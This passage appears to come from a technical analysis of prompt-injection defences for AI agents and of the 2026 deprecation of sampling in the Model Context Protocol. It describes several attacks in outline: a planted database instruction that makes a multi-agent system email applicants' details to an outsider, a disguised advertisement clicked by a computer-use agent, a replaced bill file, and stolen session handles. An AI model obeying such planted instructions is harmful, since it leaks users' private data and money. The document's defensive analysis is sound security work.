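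The labels also contributed to the perfect security score. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels could not miss an attack in the benchmark. A company labelling its own data would have no list of the fields attackers will use.

As tested, FIDES treats a reply to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls. In EchoLeak, displaying the reply leaked the data. Costa and colleagues note that a developer can check replies too. An application like Copilot would need that check.

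### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) needs no special interpreter. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not act without human approval or another reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's three conditions for a data leak but extended it to cover other harmful actions.

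Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The developer could let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, deny it access to the user's real inbox, or require approval before it sends anything to a stranger. Each option removes something a user might want. Saxton's system, which restricts an agent after it reads a web page, is based on similar reasoning.

Meta's rule is much easier to apply than CaMeL but cruder. CaMeL can let an agent read a stranger's email and then send a reply, as long as the plan and the policy allow it. Under Meta's rule, an agent that also had access to the private inbox would need supervision. Meta acknowledges that the rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning, and that it does not prevent less serious results such as misinformation in the agent's answer. Meta does not report how many attacks the rule stops or how many tasks it keeps agents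 from completing.

### Fewer approvals and higher costs

Comparing agents by how many tasks they complete may be unfair to CaMeL and FIDES. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that many real agents already ask for approval before every consequential action. Benchmarks let the undefended agent act as if a person had approved everything, but count a task as failed when a policy blocks the defended agent. If both agents may ask for approval, information-flow tracking can save the user work, because the defended agent only has to ask about actions that break a policy.

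The Prudentia agent adds knowledge of the policies to FIDES so that the model can plan around them. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals than FIDES did, and it reduced the total number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains ten things to do, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions. But that one decision matters much more, because a user who overlooks a planted eleventh item approves that too.

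Garby and colleagues built a related agent that lets the planning model mark some untrusted data as acceptable before the agent reads it. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with its checks on, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. But it enforced only some of CaMeL's policies, so the comparison favours Garby's agent. Attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where the data came from cannot distinguish a real bill from a fake one in the same file.

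CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a plan before the agent runs any of it, so the agent doesn't carry out the first half of a plan that a policy would later block. It can also enforce rules about the order of steps, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. It covered 22 of the 28 AgentDojo policies they compared. The other six depend on facts known only while the plan is running, such as who can currently read a shared file.

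*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted both CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planning model cannot see the screen, so it has to prepare for many possible situations. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it resends the full history to the planning model at every step.

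Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five plans worked. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the CaMeL version solved 62 by that measure but only 31 with a single plan. An attacker could still exploit branches already in the plan. For example, a plan that included closing cookie notices could lead the agent to click on an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice.

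### Several agents, and sampling

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as coming from the user. The third agent then also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

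The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter prevents tool results from entering the instructions. No attack succeeded against it in the AgentDojo-based tests. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

None of the evaluations of CaMeL, FIDES or their extensions described here includes an MCP sampling request or reports results from a system in everyday use, so their success rates can't be applied to sampling. These designs trust the user's message and treat tool results as suspect, whereas a sampling request puts a server's text in the user role. The failure between agents is the closest published case, because there too a model received someone else's text as an instruction from its user.

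## The 2026 decision to retire sampling

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol deprecated sampling on 28 July 2026, so researchers now have little reason to test CaMeL or FIDES on it. Van Gent (2026) had argued for the deprecation in April in a formal proposal, *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (SEP-2577). The proposal also covered roots, which specify the folders a server should work in, and logging, which carries a server's log messages to the client. Contributors had chosen the three features at a meeting because their adoption was lowest relative to their complexity.

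### Why the maintainers gave it up

Van Gent, one of the protocol's core maintainers, argues mainly that few clients support sampling, although it has been available since November 2024. He attributes this partly to its complexity, because a client has to get approval, choose a model, handle the security risks and manage loops of tool calls. The maintainers had added those loops less than five months earlier to make sampling more useful. His other argument is that servers can call a model provider directly, which gives them full control over the model and its settings.

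Developers outside the project had made the same complaint about adoption. Azzam (2025), in *The Lowest Common Denominator Trap*, wrote that "almost nothing" supported sampling, and named only VS Code's GitHub Copilot extension and the coding assistant Amp as exceptions. A server that relied on sampling would therefore fail for nearly everyone. Server developers had a reason to avoid it, so client developers had little reason to add it.

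The evidence for sampling's low adoption is a list of the applications that support it, not a count of their users. The maintainers acknowledge in their policy on retiring features that the project has no shared usage data.

The proposal lists security as a benefit near its end. Van Gent calls sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features because it creates openings for prompt injection and data exfiltration. He does not mention Unit 42, and neither do the maintainers' announcements of the release.

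The timetable also suggests that the maintainers did not see an emergency. The Model Context Protocol's policy normally requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal. The maintainers can shorten this to 90 days for a vulnerability that has a published advisory or that attackers are known to be exploiting, if nothing can reduce the risk in the meantime. Sampling got the ordinary twelve months, and it was a poor candidate for the shorter period anyway because a host can reduce the risk by refusing to support it.

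*MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), a later migration guide on the Agentic AI Foundation's website, gives security more weight. Jaiswal explains that sampling "complicated trust boundaries" by letting servers call back into the client's model. Jaiswal does not mention Unit 42 either.

### What "deprecated" means

Sampling is deprecated but still works. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features*, a deprecated feature remains in the specification, but new programs should not adopt it and existing ones should move away from it. The maintainers can remove sampling no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, and they may keep it for much longer.

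Developers have received conflicting information about the final step, removal. When Model Context Protocol (2026) published a near-final version of the release in May, it said that removal would require a separate proposal. The policy the maintainers adopted allows them to remove a deprecated feature without one.

Even removing sampling from the protocol will not end its use everywhere, because a client and server that agree on an older version will still have it. Van Gent describes deprecation as good for security, but the benefit comes only when hosts stop supporting sampling, because a malicious server can do as much as before through any host that still supports it.

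The official software libraries warn developers who use the old sampling functions, but those warnings normally appear in logs and development tools, which ordinary users don't see. Deprecation could leave users worse off for a while, since companies have little reason to improve the review screen for a feature that is going away. VS Code plans to remove the harness with the documented sampling log in February 2027, five months before the protocol's maintainers can remove sampling itself.

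### One tool call in several trips

The July release also changed how a sampling request reaches the client. Previously, a server kept the tool call open, sent its request and waited. This worked poorly for large services, which run many copies of a server and spread incoming messages among them. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman, 2026) explains that the answer to one copy's request may go to another copy that has no record of it. A shared database would solve this, but the paper considers it extremely expensive for something as simple as a weather tool.

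In a multi round-trip request, the server ends the call by saying what it still needs, and the client repeats the call with the answer. The flight search would work like this:

1. The client calls the `findBestFlight` tool.
2. The server collects the 47 flights and replies that it needs input. The reply contains the sampling request and can include saved state, such as the list of flights. The first call is now over.
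3. The client shows the prompt to the user, if the host offers a review, and runs the model. It can then show the user the model's answer.
4. The client calls `findBestFlight` again, with the answer and an exact copy of the saved state.
5. Any copy of the server can now pick three flights and return them.

The server can also respond to the second call with another request, which starts a further round.

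The old standalone message no longer works on new connections, but the sampling request it carried can still be sent in embedded form. In the official Python library, these embedded requests "hit the same callbacks" as before, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*. These callbacks are the functions that a client's developer wrote to handle sampling. A callback that ran prompts without showing them to anyone will keep doing so.

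This also explains some apparently contradictory advice. The specification tells developers to replace sampling with direct calls to a model provider, while the Python guide tells them to replace the old sampling call with a multi round-trip request, which only changes how the request is sent. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling and roots* describes how to write such a request so that it works on both old and new connections without a deprecation warning.

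Under the new pattern, the first call ends before the user starts reading, so a network time limit can't cut a careful review short. The server can still set a deadline by making saved state expire, and Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* recommends that it expire after a short time.

Refusing is now simpler for the client but may be worse for the user. The client no longer has to send an error, because the server is not waiting for a reply. But the client must produce the requested input before it repeats the call, so a user who refuses the prompt and does not edit it into something acceptable gets no flights. A server may also ask again each time the client repeats the call.

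The security rules for multi round-trip requests mostly protect the server. A dishonest client could alter the saved state, for example to change the price of an order, so the server must treat that state as if an attacker had written it. The rules include no comparable check on the prompt that the server sends to the user's model.

### A limit on when servers can ask

Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request* (2026), or SEP-2260, allows a server to request sampling only while it is handling a request from the client. The proposal's example of a forbidden use is a background task that wakes up every 60 seconds and asks for a model run. Roth and colleagues narrowed the rule so that a server can ask for input when the client calls a tool, reads a resource such as a file, or fetches a prompt template, but not when it only lists the server's tools.

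A malicious server can ignore most of the protocol's rules for servers, but it can't easily ignore the rule against unprompted sampling requests. New connections have no channel for these requests, and on older connections the client should reject them with an error.

The rule would not have stopped Unit 42's attacks, because it controls when a server may send a prompt and the attacks depended on what the prompt contained. In all three demonstrations, the server sent its prompt during a tool call that followed from the user's request. SEP-2260 explicitly permits this, and gives the example of a tool that uses the client's model to analyse data.

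SEP-2260 could still limit resource theft in a host that runs prompts without review. A server that requested one 1,000-word story every minute would request 1,440 stories a day, costing about $77 at the Fable 5.2 rate. If the server could make requests only when a developer used its tool, and the developer did so 20 times a day, one story per call would cost about $1.07 a day. But SEP-2260 does not limit the number of requests within a call.

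The maintainers wrote in their May announcement of the rule that a user is "never prompted out of nowhere", because each request follows from something the user "(or their agent)" started. The words in brackets weaken that promise, because an agent that works alone for an hour may call dozens of tools, and its user may not know which call led to the prompt on the screen.

### When servers use their own models

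A company that runs a server on its own computers and calls a model provider with its own API key pays for the model. It may pass the cost on in its prices, but it can no longer make the user's model write unwanted stories at the user's expense.

The result may be different for a server on the user's own machine. Its developer is unlikely to include a private key in a program that anyone can download, so the user may have to supply one. The user would then still pay, and the server would hold the key, which sampling was designed to avoid. A malicious server could spend money through that key without showing the client anything, up to any limit the user had set with the provider. Many servers already handle credentials this way. According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap, existing servers "lean on pasted API keys".

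| | Sampling | Remote server with its operator's key | Local server with the user's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the model | The user's side | The operator | The user |
| Who chooses the model | The client | The operator | Usually the server's developer |
| Who receives the prompt | The client and its model provider | The server's model provider | The server's model provider |
| Can the user review the prompt? | Yes, if the host shows it | Only if the server offers a way | Only if the server offers a way |
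| How the output reaches the user's agent | In the tool result | In the tool result | In the tool result |

*Beyond Tools and Resources*, Vaz's conference slides arguing for sampling, objects to direct calls because they happen "silently inside the server", where users can't see, edit or reject the prompt. Users whose hosts displayed every prompt do lose that control, but most users never had it because most hosts never supported sampling.

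The change also affects privacy. A code summariser receives the user's code either way. With sampling, the code then goes to a model provider that the user or their employer already uses, whereas a direct call sends it to one that the server's side chose, which may have different rules on storing data or training on it. However, the server can no longer ask the client to add material from other servers to the prompt.

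Direct calls leave the main injection route open, because the server still writes the tool result that enters the agent's context. Unit 42's planted instruction could arrive in that result. Attacks through tool results still succeeded about half the time in Maloyan and Namiot's tests, but sampling attacks succeeded more often, so retiring sampling may help somewhat.

An injection can also affect the server's own model. If an airline hid an instruction in its flight data, that model might recommend the airline's flights, and the user's agent would receive only the recommendation. With sampling, the host could have scanned or logged the prompt that contained the airline's text, but when the server calls its model directly, the server's operator has to do this instead.

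### The dispute over who protects the new design

Several security writers argue that the July release shifts security work away from the protocol. They are mainly concerned about the end of sessions. Previously, message headers carried a session identifier, which the model never received. Now, a server that needs to store something between calls, such as a shopping basket, can give the model an identifier called a handle, which the model includes in later calls.

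Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, warns that a handle is part of the conversation, so it can end up in a shared transcript or a support ticket. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, adds that an attacker could use prompt injection to obtain a handle. Both conclude that the endpoint, here the user's machine, now has to provide more of the protection. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, instead assign most of the new duties to the people who build and run servers.

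Zavodchik and colleagues have the better argument about handles. A server that checks the user's identity on every call would reject a stolen handle, but software on the victim's machine can't make the server perform that check. The specification requires servers to verify saved state that affects access, but as Zavodchik and colleagues point out, developers have to build the check themselves.

Servers never had to respect roots, as Van Gent explains, and according to the Python guide, roots are not a form of access control. So Pik is also mistaken to describe roots as the protocol's one structural barrier against servers reading files outside their task, and to treat the deprecation of roots as the loss of that barrier.

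Pik works for Backslash Security, which sells endpoint protection, and Zavodchik and colleagues work for Akamai, which also sells security products for AI systems. Kale draws on both companies' analyses. The companies' commercial interests do not make the risk to handles less real, and Pik also calls the new specification "good engineering".

The maintainers' reasons were mostly practical. In its proposal to remove the opening handshake, Model Context Protocol explained that a server that has to remember earlier messages is harder to run reliably on many machines. Clients also used sessions differently. Some opened one for each tool call and others opened one each time the application started, according to Model Context Protocol's proposal to remove sessions. This made sessions unreliable for storing data, and probably also a less dependable security boundary than the critics imply.

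In the release announcement, the maintainers report that making handles visible to the model works better than hiding session state, because the model can pass a handle from one tool to another (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Pik and Kale object to this visibility because an attacker may also be able to reach anything the model can read and repeat.

The protocol never enforced the review of a server's prompts, so the host was already responsible for it. When a server calls its own model, that responsibility moves from the user's machine to whoever runs the server. The claim that security has moved to the endpoint therefore does not fit sampling well.

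### No successor on the roadmap

In August, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) announced five priorities for the protocol in *The New MCP Roadmap*, and none would replace sampling. The maintainers had not updated the detailed roadmap by late November. That roadmap covers the next six to twelve months and is not a firm commitment, so they could still add a replacement.

The nearest item is server-initiated events, which would let a server notify a client that a long job had finished. These events would not request a model run, but if a host passed their text to an agent, they would give outside text another way into the context, possibly while the user was away.

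Other plans could affect prompt injection more directly. One would let clients load tool descriptions as needed instead of loading them all at the start. This could keep some poisoned descriptions out of conversations that don't need those tools, although the descriptions would still come from servers. The maintainers are also discussing a way to distinguish a client with a person present from an agent running alone. This might eventually help a server determine whether anyone was there to review a request, but not whether they had read it.

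The maintainers could bring sampling back if someone wrote a new proposal explaining what had changed since its deprecation. According to the roadmap, proposals outside its five priorities face a longer queue and "a higher bar for justification".
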